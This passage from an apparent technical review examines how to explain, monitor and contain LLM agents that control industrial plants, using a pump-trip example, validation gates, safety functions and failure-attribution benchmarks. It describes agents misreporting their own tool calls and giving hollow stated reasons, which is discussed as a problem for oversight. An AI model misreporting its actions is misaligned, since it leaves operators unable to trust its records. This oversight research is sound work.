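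The runs can also differ by chance, even when the change has no effect. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to hold chance constant when an LLM controls equipment. The software saves the random numbers used to choose the model's words, edits the operator's request and replays the run with the same numbers. It also estimates the random disturbances in the environment and feeds them into a simulation. If the simulation is accurate, any difference in the outcome comes from the edited request. A plant would need control over the model's random numbers, so the method mainly suits models it runs itself.

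Predicting what an agent would do in another scenario must involve comparing the meanings of actions, because a method that compares only words can mislead when the same word means different things. In an example from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent that meets a bear picks option 2, which is to hide. In the alternative scenario, it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. A word-by-word method makes option 2 more likely and predicts that a cautious agent will be brave.

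Plant engineers may also want to compare whole strategies. Kim and colleagues let a user ask what would have happened if the controller had held a different voltage for some time, behaved more conservatively or followed a simple on-off rule. For the pump, an engineer might ask how the morning would have gone if the agent had left the flow at 80% until someone inspected the pump.

### Structured decision records

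A structured decision record has fixed fields for the agent's reasons, and the agent or its software fills them in during the run. In Vispute and Kadam's format, each step has an intent (why the agent took the action), an observation (what it concluded from the result) and an inference (how that changed its strategy). If the agent revises its plan, the record names the step that prompted the revision. The record gives the final verdict with a confidence score, the steps that support the verdict, and the alternatives the agent rejected, each with the step that ruled it out.

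Those links make errors easier to find, as the paper's own example happens to show. The agent rules out a network fault, giving the reason "All nodes reachable" and citing step 1. But step 1 only looked up the machines' addresses, not whether the machines respond. A reader can spot the mistake quickly because the record names the step.

Fixed fields also let engineers search many runs at once. After the pump trip, the plant would want to find every other alarm the agent had closed because of the same manual. A trace could list the runs that retrieved the manual, and a decision record could narrow that list to those in which the agent cited the manual as grounds for closing the alarm. Vispute and Kadam have published the format and a plan for evaluating it, but not yet the results.

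How much the fields can be trusted depends on what fills them in. In *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026), fixed rules remove any option that breaks a policy, and the system records each rejected option with the rule that excluded it. Anyone can confirm that these are the real reasons by recomputing the decision from the record. Chernov could answer all six audit questions from this record, but only two from an ordinary log of approved and refused requests, though Chernov also chose the questions. The test did not cover how the system ranks the remaining options, so it does not show whether such a record would explain why the pump agent preferred 95% to 80%.

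### The Vector Institute study

Chaduvula and colleagues at the Vector Institute in Toronto made the most direct attempt to compare explanations of single predictions with explanations of whole runs. To test explanations of single predictions, they trained two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They then altered the text slightly and checked whether the most influential words kept the same ranking. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for the logistic regression and 0.61 for the neural network.

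The agent runs came from two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and its agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. AssistantBench has 33 tasks that require searching the web, and its agent ran on GPT-4.1. Both models date from 2025, so current agents may fail in other ways. GPT-5 read the trace of each run and judged whether the agent had violated any of six rubrics, or written standards of good behaviour. The researchers did not tell GPT-5 whether the run had succeeded, though some traces may have made that obvious.

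The airline results were as follows.

| Rubric | A violation means the agent | Failed runs with a violation | Successful runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | Lost track of facts or progress | 53% | 19% |
| Intent alignment | Acted against the goal of the task | 63% | 42% |
| Plan adherence | Did not keep to a coherent plan | 21% | 13% |
| Tool choice | Picked an unsuitable tool | 26% | 29% |
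| Error recovery | Missed an error or did not recover from it | 68% | 68% |
| Tool correctness | Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

Inconsistent state tracking was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs succeeded 73.5% of the time without this violation and 37.5% of the time with it. The pump agent's error was related, since a wrong value entered its state early and stayed there.

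The percentages correspond to small counts, 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the study elsewhere lists 22 failures and 28 successes. If the violation were unrelated to failure, chance would still produce a gap this extreme about 3% of the time, and testing six rubrics made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. The pattern did not appear in AssistantBench, where the judge found the violation in 45% of failed runs and in one of the two successful ones. Poor tool choice stood out there, appearing in 48% of failures and neither success, but two successes are too few to support a comparison.

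The link between violation and failure is also only a correlation. Hard tasks may cause an agent both to lose track of the state and to fail for other reasons, so fixing its state tracking might raise the success rate by much less than 36 points. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that using an LLM judge makes the labels somewhat subjective.

The study concludes that attribution cannot reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run. That seems likely, but the study does not test it directly. The 0.86 measures how stable a ranking is, and a stable ranking can still be wrong. The agent experiments measure which violations accompany failure. The study never used both methods to search for the same known fault. The closest it came to a direct comparison was applying SHAP to a simple model that predicted success from the six rubrics. SHAP ranked intent alignment, state tracking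 and tool correctness as the most influential inputs. This is a sensible summary of 50 runs, but it cannot identify what went wrong in any one of them.

The study also does not isolate the value of recorded reasons. The judge worked from the actions, tool calls, observations and intermediate state in each trace, and nobody compared its verdicts with and without the agent's written reasoning. Supporters of complete records could cite the same results in support of their position.

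### A Minimal Explanation Packet for the pump

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that an explanation should always come in a Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines an explanation artefact (the account a person reads) with linked evidence and verification signals that indicate how far to trust the explanation. Their suggested signals include rubric violations and the results of repeat runs. The packet below adds checks against the plant's own data.

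| Part | Content for the pump run |
|---|---|
| Explanation artefact | Step 4: "Vibration of 5.0 mm/s is below the manual's limit of 7.1 mm/s, so the alarm is within limits." Step 5: no reason recorded |
| Linked evidence | The alarm; the 5.0 reading and the time it last changed; the manual's text, edition and pump model; the commands to close the alarm and set the flow to 95% at 09:14; the software versions |
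| Verification: stated numbers match the tool results | Pass |
| Verification: the manual matches the installed pump | **Fail** |
| Verification: the sensor's reading has varied recently | **Fail** |
| Verification: every action has a reason | **Fail** at step 5 |
| Verification: repeat runs with a limit of 4.5 mm/s | Not yet done |

The artefact alone would reassure a reader, while the failed checks would lead the maintenance engineer to both faults. But those two checks need the equipment register and the sensor's history, so someone must plan them in advance. If the packet had contained only the agent's own material, the wrong verdict would have gone undetected at step 4.

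*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller packet with rejected alternatives, triggered safety rules, signatures and timestamps. Software uses the packet as a gate, releasing a decision only if the signatures are valid, the hashes match the trace and the agent's plan agrees closely enough with its recorded actions. Otherwise, it alerts a person and reverses the decision. Raza and colleagues have not tested this design. In a plant, the gate would have to act before the command reached the equipment, because lowering the flow afterwards cannot undo a trip.

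### Matching reasons with the log

Chaduvula and colleagues themselves call reasoning traces "necessary but insufficient" because the traces are only self-reports. They propose matching each stated intention with the logged action, the tool's output and the resulting change in the agent's state, and flagging any difference between what the agent wrote and what it did.

Vispute and Kadam have designed software to do much of this. Three recorders, which the agent cannot switch off, capture its tool calls, shell commands and file changes. After each run, another program compares these records with the agent's own account and calculates a score from 0 to 1. The score falls if the agent reports a call that never happened, omits one that did or misstates its inputs. In their own deployment, an agent once reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had gone to Ashburn. Neither the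 log nor the agent's account would have exposed the mistake alone, because each showed a reasonable search.

This answers part of the objection from engineers who prefer to log only facts. A false reason does the most harm when nobody can check it, and matching makes many reasons checkable. Vispute and Kadam also compare agents' reasons with doctors' case notes, which are self-reported too but still essential to audits. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an auditor can question a doctor about a doubtful note, whereas an LLM would answer the same question with another self-report.

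Some of the practical objections also weaken if the agent writes a short reason in a fixed field, because the plant then does not need the model's full reasoning text, which providers may hide or forbid customers to log. However, Vispute and Kadam warn that a model may fill the fields with plausible but empty phrases, and that the quality of the record depends on the prompt.

Matching an agent's stated reason against the log cannot confirm that it is the real reason. The pump agent's account of step 4 cites a reading and a limit that are both in the log, so it would match completely even if the model had not based its decision on comparing the two.

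## The case for limiting what an agent can break

Some engineers try to reduce the need for explanations. They argue that if nobody can confirm why an agent acted, the plant should limit what any one action can do and check each action before it takes effect. Vyas and colleagues let the LLM propose actions but never execute them, and they regard the check on each proposal before it reaches the equipment as the most consequential design decision.

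Timing is the best argument for this view. Even a perfect explanation would have helped only if someone had read it in the 40 minutes between the pump agent's last command and the trip. A check on that command could have stopped it before the flow changed. The check would have worked equally well whether the agent had trusted a bad sensor, used the wrong manual or followed a habit from earlier alarms. Separation also makes diagnosis easier, because fewer parts could have caused the failure.

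### How control engineers locate a fault

Control engineers plan for fault isolation before anything breaks. Their basic tool is the residual, the difference between two values that should agree. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Varga, 2019) describes the usual procedure, in which software computes several residuals, compares the size of each with a threshold, and records a 1 if it exceeds the threshold and a 0 otherwise. The pattern of ones and zeros that a fault produces is called its signature.

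Suppose the pump had two vibration sensors, with readings y₁ and y₂, and a model that estimated the vibration as m from the pump's speed and flow. The differences between each pair of these values give three residuals.

| Part at fault | y₁ − y₂ | y₁ − m | y₂ − m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If sensor 1 froze at 5.0 mm/s while sensor 2 read 6.1 and the model estimated 5.9, the residuals would have sizes of 1.1, 0.9 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the signature is (1,1,0), which points to sensor 1. A plant that computed only y₁ − y₂ would detect the fault but could not isolate it to one of the two sensors.

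The method misses small faults because its threshold has to be higher than the normal noise. If the true vibration were 5.3, the frozen reading of 5.0 would go undetected. Any two unrelated faults at once would usually give (1,1,1), so the pattern would not show which two had occurred. Varga shows that a system generally needs at least as many measurements as it has possible faults and unknown disturbances combined to separate any combination of simultaneous faults.

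The choice of residuals strongly affects which faults engineers can detect and tell apart. In *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020), seven residuals on a turbocharged engine gave two air-flow faults the same signature and missed a third fault. Adding five residuals separated the first two faults and revealed the third. But two other faults affected all twelve residuals, so engineers would need another measurement, or more information than whether each residual responded, to tell those apart.

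The model can be learned from data instead of derived from equations. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) trains neural networks on normal operation and uses them to build residuals. This helps when nobody has written down the physics of an old machine, but it adds networks that can themselves be wrong.

### Applying the idea to an agent

An agent also depends on documents and permissions, which a plant can check separately in much the same way. Three checks would cover the pump agent's main inputs and its permissions.

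| Fault | Data-age check | Document-version check | Permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Manual for another pump | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Command beyond the agent's authority | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each check responds to only one fault, so simultaneous faults can be told apart. The pump run would produce (1,1,0), which indicates faults in both the sensor and the manual.

The data-age check has to use the time the value last changed, because a frozen sensor can keep sending 5.0 with a new timestamp every second. The check identifies bad evidence but not its cause, so a technician would still have to find out whether the fault is in the sensor, its cable or the software that stores its readings.

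The LLM's own judgement is harder to check because there is usually no second measurement of the right decision. The maintenance system in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) creates one. In production, an LLM summarises a machine's condition while a separate program works out the condition from explicit rules. The system compares the two results, and its developers use the disagreements to find reasoning errors and improve the prompts. As with y₁ − y₂ alone, a disagreement shows that either the LLM or the rules are wrong but not which. The system only advises on maintenance, so it is evidence that companies can run such a comparison in practice, but not that the comparison makes direct control safe.

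### Separating plans from commands

An agent that both plans and executes can turn a mistaken plan into a physical event in one step. *From Detection to Action* divides the work. One LLM agent chooses the state the plant should move to, another turns that choice into commands, a simulator runs the commands, and mostly rule-based software approves or rejects the result.

On a simulated module that mixes liquids from several tanks, this system recovered from faults in all 60 runs with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. That is a good result for the planning, but the runs did not test whether the checks would stop a bad proposal, because none of the LLM's proposals needed correcting.

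Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do if a check fails. Ren and colleagues recommend giving each tool a defined function, input format and access rights, and holding any action that needs human authorisation until someone records their approval. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) applies the principle in a simulated chemical plant. Its agent can change a controller's target or the feed rate, start a standby pump, or request a few auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling. It cannot retune controllers, write directly to a valve or change the limits at which the plant trips.

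The validation layer applies fixed, deterministic checks that every proposed action must pass before it reaches the plant. Vyas and colleagues compare two ways of building this layer. Rule checks confirm, for example, that the named valve exists and that the plant can move from its present state to the proposed one. They run almost instantly, so the LLM can retry many times, but they do not show how the plant will respond. Simulation checks copy the plant's state into a digital twin (a software model of the plant), apply the action and run the model forward. This can catch targets that are within range but that the plant cannot reach. Simulation is much slower, so the system has time for only a few attempts, and each rejection should include which limit the action broke and by how much.

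Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, combine both kinds in a series of gates for judging proposed actions:

1. The record of the action is complete and valid.
2. The evidence is available, current and consistent with the plant's state.
3. The record addresses the relevant hazard.
4. The action fits the agent's authority and the plant's procedures.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

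An action that fails any gate is ineligible, so a persuasive rationale cannot make up for a stale reading. Asking for verification, holding and escalating to a person all count as proper actions when the evidence is poor. The agent's authority can shrink during an incident, but the model's output cannot expand it. Misra and colleagues, some of whom work for Refiant, designed the gates to evaluate agents' advice offline. Vyas and Mercangöz use them to check actions before they reach a running simulation, and the LLM's diagnosis counts only as a hypothesis, never as the required evidence.

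### Safety functions that do not depend on the agent

Even a good validation layer can pass a dangerous command, so plants keep their safety functions separate from it. IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Standards for AI in safety functions are less advanced. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) found only guidelines and a specification still in development, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

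That work also gives an example of the separation. Its AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through an enclosed space and shows operators the result. An independent emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic, so a fault in the AI or in the software that monitors it cannot disable the shutdown. This fits the safety agencies' advice to keep LLMs out of safety decisions. However, both systems can use the same input data, so a bad sensor could cause errors in both at once.

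An independent monitor also changes what engineers have to prove. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one for AI in cars that detects when the AI has failed without reporting an error and then brings the car to a safe state. The safety case can rest on the monitor, which is much simpler to verify than the AI, but engineers still have to show that it detects enough of the failures that matter.

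A correct safety command can also fail physically. In the plant simulated by Vyas and Mercangöz, a safety function may command a vent to open fully when a fault has limited the valve to 20%. A safety function that works may still leave the plant with a large loss, as when the pump's protection system worked correctly but the plant lost the pump. Safety functions are therefore a last defence, and the plant needs earlier defences to protect production.

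### Stopping the agent and falling back

In software engineering, a "circuit breaker" is a mechanism that cuts off a component after repeated failures, and an industrial agent can have one too. In the design by Vyas and colleagues, the LLM gets a fixed number of attempts to produce an acceptable action, then control passes to a fallback that engineers have prepared. They suggest counting repeats of the same kind of failure, because an agent that breaks the same limit three times probably won't find an acceptable action. *From Detection to Action* uses a time limit instead and hands control to the safety system if no safe plan appears in time.

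The fallback can have several steps. After a failed check, the pump agent could lose its permission to change the flow but still read sensors and offer advice. Fixed rules would hold the last verified setpoint of 80%. If the vibration rose, an operator would take manual control. The trip would remain available throughout. Misra and colleagues trace the principle to the Simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs only while a trusted module can still keep the system safe or hand over to a verified backup. Simplex therefore has to switch while the backup can still handle the danger.

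Someone or something must decide when to step down. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes software that flags inputs unlike those the agent has learned from. An operator then looks at the agent's reasoning and decides whether to let it continue, interrupt it or start a conservative fallback. Flehmig and colleagues have not tested the design, and they warn that such detectors raise many false alarms and that the operator needs time to think. The detector would also have missed the pump's frozen sensor, because 5.0 mm/s was an ordinary reading.

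### The pump run with checks in place

The flow limits alone would not have helped. The table applies five possible checks to the run, with invented rules.

| Check | Rule | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint range | Flow stays between 60% and 100% | 95% | Pass |
| Permission | The agent may close alarms and set the flow | It did only these | Pass |
| Data age | Vibration has varied in the past 10 minutes | No change for hours | **Stop** |
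| Document version | The manual matches the installed pump | Manual for an older model | **Stop** |
| Simulation | Predicted vibration stays below the limit | Starts from 5.0, with a limit of 7.1 | Probably pass |

A data-age check would have stopped the run before the agent closed the alarm. The flow would have stayed at 80%, and an operator could have sent someone to measure the vibration by hand. But the check would have saved the pump only because the sensor was frozen. With a working sensor, the run would have passed this check, and the wrong manual would still have led the agent to close the alarm. Only the document check covers that case. The simulation needs the most resources of the checks and is the least useful here, because it would repeat both of the agent's errors.

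It also matters where a check is placed. If the data-age check applied only to flow changes, it would stop step 5 but not step 4. The pump would keep vibrating at 80% flow with its alarm closed, and nobody would have a reason to look at it.

Vyas and Mercangöz observed a similar in-range mistake in their simulation. While a drum was leaking liquid, an agent with no validation beyond basic command and range checks lowered the drum's target level, which made the plant withdraw even more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened. With a simulation check, the system instead reduced the feed and adjusted a column temperature, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

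### Five kinds of validation in one simulated plant

The drum leak was one of 20 fault scenarios in the most direct test of validation so far. The simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. It has eight ordinary controllers, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. The faults ranged from one failed pump to three problems at once. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

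The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios when Vyas and Mercangöz tested four small language models with five kinds of validation. With "basic checks", the software confirmed only that a command was valid and in range. The LLM judge was a second call to the same model. The rule gates were the first four gates from *ADMITBench*, and the last column adds the fifth, a simulation. GPT-5 nano appears twice because it also ran in a mode that let it intervene every five minutes while a fault lasted.

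| Model | Basic checks | LLM judge | Simulation | Rule gates | Gates and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Most of the improvement came from having an agent at all. Further validation made almost no difference for Qwen and Mistral. It seemed to help more when the agent intervened often, as GPT-5 nano did in the first row, or when the model was weak.

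The result for Llama looks like the best evidence for rule gates, but the gates may have helped by prompting it to act rather than by blocking bad actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing when it had only basic checks, but with the gates it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The gates require a structured record from the agent and return feedback on what is missing, which may be why it acted. That would still be useful to a plant, but it is a different benefit from containment.

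Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could easily be chance. Vyas and Mercangöz helped write the gates they tested. The simulation check used an exact copy of the plant, including its true state, which would not be available for a real plant. Every version had narrow permissions and independent safety functions, so the experiment cannot show how much those contributed. It compares only the layers added on top of them.

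### Decision logic that people can read

A stricter view is that the decision itself should follow logic that an engineer can read before the system goes live. The best-known statement of this view is a 2019 article by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who urged people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Rudin argued that an explanation separate from a model must differ from it somewhere, because if the two always matched, people could use the explanation instead of the model. The explanation will therefore sometimes be wrong, and the reader cannot tell when.

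Rudin also disputed the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. One example was a list of three rules, based on age, sex and criminal record, that predicted whether a person would be arrested again about as well as a proprietary tool used in American courts. The argument works best for data in which each column has a clear meaning, such as a plant's sensor readings. It is weaker for the tasks that make people want to use LLMs, such as finding the right passage in a 300-page manual.

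For the pump, the readable logic could be a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and permitted moves between them. An alarm could move from "open" to "closed" only with a recent reading and a matching manual. The flow could rise only from a state called "pump verified". An engineer could inspect every path in advance and spot any that led straight from a closed alarm to a higher flow. The LLM could still search for the manual, but it would not decide what happened next. Vyas and colleagues, who favour LLM planners, accept that an LLM is the wrong tool where a set of rules already covers the problem.

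Writing such machines by hand takes a lot of work, so Kolonin and Dvortsevoy (2026), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Industrial Automation*, try to extract them from plant data. They used 55 signals from a district heating and water system, with 2,106 hourly measurements of each. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace each signal's values with two or three typical levels.
2. Group signals that rise and fall together, using a correlation above 0.9.
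3. Look for signals whose past values help to predict another signal, a relationship called Granger causality.
4. Treat each combination of levels in a group as a state, and record the moves between states.

With all 55 signals in one machine, the data contained 1,968 states. Almost every hour was unique, so there was no repeated behaviour to learn from. With the signals in eight smaller groups, the number of states fell to between 3 and 135 per group. Kolonin and Dvortsevoy describe this as a reduction of three orders of magnitude, but their figures give a factor of about 15 for the largest group and 650 for the smallest. The groups they list contain only 39 of the 55 signals.

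The result is a set of maps small enough for people to read, but it is not yet a controller. Kolonin and Dvortsevoy still have to build the predictive models and measure their accuracy. They also concede that Granger causality can give the wrong direction of cause and effect where automatic controllers operate, as they do throughout a plant. Reducing each signal to two or three levels may also lose important information. If 5.0 and 6.0 mm/s fell into the same level, the machine could not distinguish the pump's false reading from its true one.

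Readability did allow one correction. The data appeared to link the return-water temperature at one substation with the cold-water temperature at another. The link vanished after Kolonin and Dvortsevoy removed the seasonal trend, and they rejected it, attributing it to a shared outside factor. A similar false link inside a large neural network would be much harder to find.

### Unforeseen faults, lost flexibility and common causes

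Critics of containment point out that rules catch only what the people who wrote them foresaw. In an offline test by Vyas and Mercangöz, the gates let through eight of 20 proposals that the researchers had designed to be inadmissible. The gates did stop attempts to bypass a safety function and requests that lacked evidence or skipped a procedure. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete procedures or incorrect limits in the rules can produce misleading verdicts.

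Checks on single actions can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. In one scenario, a vent gradually lost capacity, and the agent with only basic checks repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target. Together, these actions upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The plant stopped after the original fault had gone.

Supporters can reply that a good rule can work even if nobody foresaw the particular fault. A data-age check works whether the sensor has frozen, its cable has come loose or the database has stopped updating. A limit on the total change an agent may make in an hour would cover many sequences of actions that nobody had imagined. This reply is convincing for bad data and excessive changes, but less so for a wrong decision based on good data, where the plant has to rely on simulation, a person or the safety functions.

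Limits do make an agent less flexible, and blocking it does not automatically make the plant safe. In the simulated plant, doing nothing led to a stop in 18 of 20 scenarios. The gates often rejected proposals because of incomplete records or procedure steps in the wrong order, which may have little to do with the merit of the action. The simulation check had a better fallback. If no proposal would fully restore the plant, it could apply the best partial remedy, as long as that was better than doing nothing.

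Validation also takes time that a plant may not have. One failed pump stopped the simulated plant in about seven minutes. Qwen with gates and simulation took an average of 398 seconds (about 6.6 minutes) to make a decision, and detecting such a fault took up to two minutes more. The experiment paused the plant while the agent worked, so this delay did not show in the results. GPT-5 nano with rule gates alone took 28 seconds, so a plant could use rule gates for urgent decisions and keep the simulation for less urgent ones.

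Vyas and Mercangöz found that in four loss-of-cooling scenarios, no single permitted action kept the plant within its safe limits. The right response was to escalate, although a combination of actions might have worked.

The most serious objection is that common causes defeat checks that look independent. If both vibration sensors drifted by the same amount, their readings would still agree with each other but not with the model. The signature would be (0,1,1), and the engineers would blame the model even though it was correct.

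The LLM judge has the same weakness. It used the same model as the agent whose work it reviewed, and it made the results worse for Llama and for GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that an agent reviewing a plant design "is not truly independent" if it is built on the same model as the agent that designed the plant, so its output should count as evidence for a human reviewer and not as verification.

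The remedy is to base the checks on different sources, which is harder than adding more checks. The pump's document check compares the manual with the equipment register. If someone replaced the pump without updating the register, the wrong manual would pass. Comparing the manual with a second copy of the register would miss the error too, but comparing it with a photograph of the pump's nameplate would catch it.

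## Whether the failing step can be found in a record

The case for complete records depends on a person or a program being able to find the fault in a good enough record. Researchers have tested this since 2025 in work on failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. By late 2026, the best programs usually found the exact step in a quarter to a half of naturally occurring failures, and they often did much better when researchers had planted the error.

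### What makes a step decisive

Most later work uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep all earlier steps, and let the later steps adapt. If τ^(i,t) is the changed run, the mistake is a decisive error when

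Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

A run can contain several decisive errors, so the decisive error step is the earliest of them:

t* = min { t : the mistake at step t is decisive }

If the failure in the pump run is the wrongly closed alarm, step 3 is the decisive step. Using the right manual there would have kept the alarm open despite the frozen reading at step 2. Correcting the reading alone would not have been enough. Checking the manual's model number before closing the alarm at step 4 would also have prevented the failure, but step 3 came earlier.

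The definition describes an experiment, but annotators usually imagine the experiment instead of running it. For Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published with the definition, three experts read 184 failed runs and judged which correction would have prevented each failure. The work took about 84 hours, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that the correction has to be run before a failure can be attributed to the agent's history.

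Other benchmarks look for a different step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is meant to catch a mistake and misses it, the benchmark attributes the failure to that component. In a plant where a program checks manuals, it would attribute the failure to the checker for letting the wrong manual through.

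In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the first failure from which the agents never recover. They found a run in the Who&When benchmark in which the coordinating agent recovered from the error that the original annotators had marked, then made up a file path that made the run fail. A program that picked the marked error would be right by Who&When's labels but wrong by AgentRx's.

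### Reading the record with a language model

Zhang and colleagues tried three simple ways of using an LLM as the investigator.

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole record and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model sees one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the record contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains. A run of 32 steps takes five decisions.

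A model that reads the record one step at a time can misidentify an error as the cause of the failure even though the agent later corrects it, because the model stops before it reaches the correction. A binary search that picks the wrong half of the record cannot go back to the other half. In 2025, the best method for finding the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for finding the failing step was right only 14.2% of the time.

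Newer models have improved some of these methods much more than others. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated all three methods on Who&When with three recent models. Binary search found the exact step in 31.5% to 37.5% of runs, but reading the whole record at once still found it in only 14.7% to 17.9%.

Step accuracy matters more to a plant than agent accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a program can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, because one agent may act many times. The pump run had only one agent, so agent accuracy would be 100% whichever step the program picked.

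Barke and colleagues give an LLM judge a log of the constraints that a run violated. Their software writes these constraints, drawing some from the tools' specifications and any written policy, and others from what has already happened in the run. Each constraint has a guard, which determines the steps it applies to, and an assertion, which either ordinary code or an LLM checks. In one run, a shopping agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. The software counted the options in the tool's reply, got a different number and logged the contradiction. The judge reads the log together with the run and chooses the failing step.

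On 39 failed retail runs, giving the judge the constraint violations raised its accuracy in identifying the failing step from 29.9% to 42.7%. A cheaper version that writes all its constraints at once cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. The extra $0.13 hardly matters when investigating a pump trip.

The pump's document-version check could serve as such a constraint, but only if the record included the pump's model.

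Violations can also point to a symptom rather than the cause. In one run, an agent falsely assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned around it. The diagnosed cause was instead a safety block at step 51, which was a real problem but a late consequence of that assumption.

### Tracing an error back to its source

The later symptoms of an error often look worse than its cause. In the pump's record, raising the flow to 95% looks more alarming than retrieving a document. Several methods therefore try to separate steps that introduce an error from steps that pass it on.

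Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, do this in four stages:

1. An LLM works out how the task should go from the instructions, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, without seeing the steps in between. It then summarises the run and marks suspicious steps.
2. It labels the links between those steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error.
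3. It ranks up to three remaining candidates and asks whether correcting each would have produced the right answer.
4. It compares its choice with the two steps on either side, in case it settled too early on a plausible one.

The first stage matters because a failed run can be internally consistent. Once the pump agent had a limit of 7.1, it made sense to close the alarm. An expectation that the agent would "use the limit for the installed pump" would give the software an outside standard to check the run against.

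Rafi and colleagues' software found the exact failing step in 46.0% of the Who&When runs by automatically generated teams of agents, and in 29.1% of the hand-crafted system's runs, which are longer. The two figures come from versions of the software that used different underlying models. On the hand-crafted system's runs, the best version came within five steps of the failing step 53.4% of the time.

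Deng and colleagues build a graph of the whole run. Some links follow from how the agents work, such as the link between a tool request and its result. An LLM finds the others by identifying where a later step used earlier information. The software then traces how each suspicious step affected the outcome. In one example, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooked one film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. The ranking was correct, so the software identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the annotators had.

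This method found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of all Who&When runs, depending on the model, which was 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points better than the best rival. Feeding its diagnoses into a system that improves agents' instructions raised success on later tasks by 6 to 15 points. A method's diagnoses can evidently be useful even if it finds the exact step in only about half of runs.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns an agent's run into a graph of reasoning and actions, then looks for ten kinds of failure, such as repeating steps for no reason or calling a tool that does not fit the agent's stated purpose. An LLM applies a rule for each kind, and a final step picks the failure that best explains the outcome.

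On Bi and colleagues' own benchmark of 303 runs with planted errors, their software found the exact step 28% to 31% of the time with two OpenAI models, compared with 2% to 4% for a plain LLM judge. The advantage was much smaller on Who&When. With GPT-5.1 and no access to the right answer, the software tied with simple step-by-step reading at 25.4% on the automatically generated part and did slightly worse on the other part. Bi and colleagues attribute this to Who&When's labels, which generally mark the first mistake, while their software often selected a later step in the same chain. That is plausible, but it also means that part of the software's advantage on their own benchmark may come from labels that better match their method.

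### Learning from other failures

Programs can also learn to recognize faulty steps. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a program on pairs of steps from the same failed run, one that annotators blamed and one that they did not, to learn which words and parts of words tell them apart. After this program picks a step, a second program reads only that step and identifies the type of error. The two programs got the agent, step and error type all correct in 77.5% of runs with planted errors, compared with 69.3% when the second program read the whole run.

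The method takes about nine milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor. It found 90.9% of the planted errors, but on natural failures it found 27.1% in one benchmark and 37.5% in another. When Duan and colleagues tested it on planted errors in agent software that it had not seen in training, it found 49.0%, compared with the 49.4% that always choosing the last step would have found.

Hiding the content words in the runs reduced the program's score on planted errors only to 86.8%, so the program may be recognising the form of a planted error more than its substance. An industrial plant could not rely on it without a collection of labelled failures from its own agents, which few will have.

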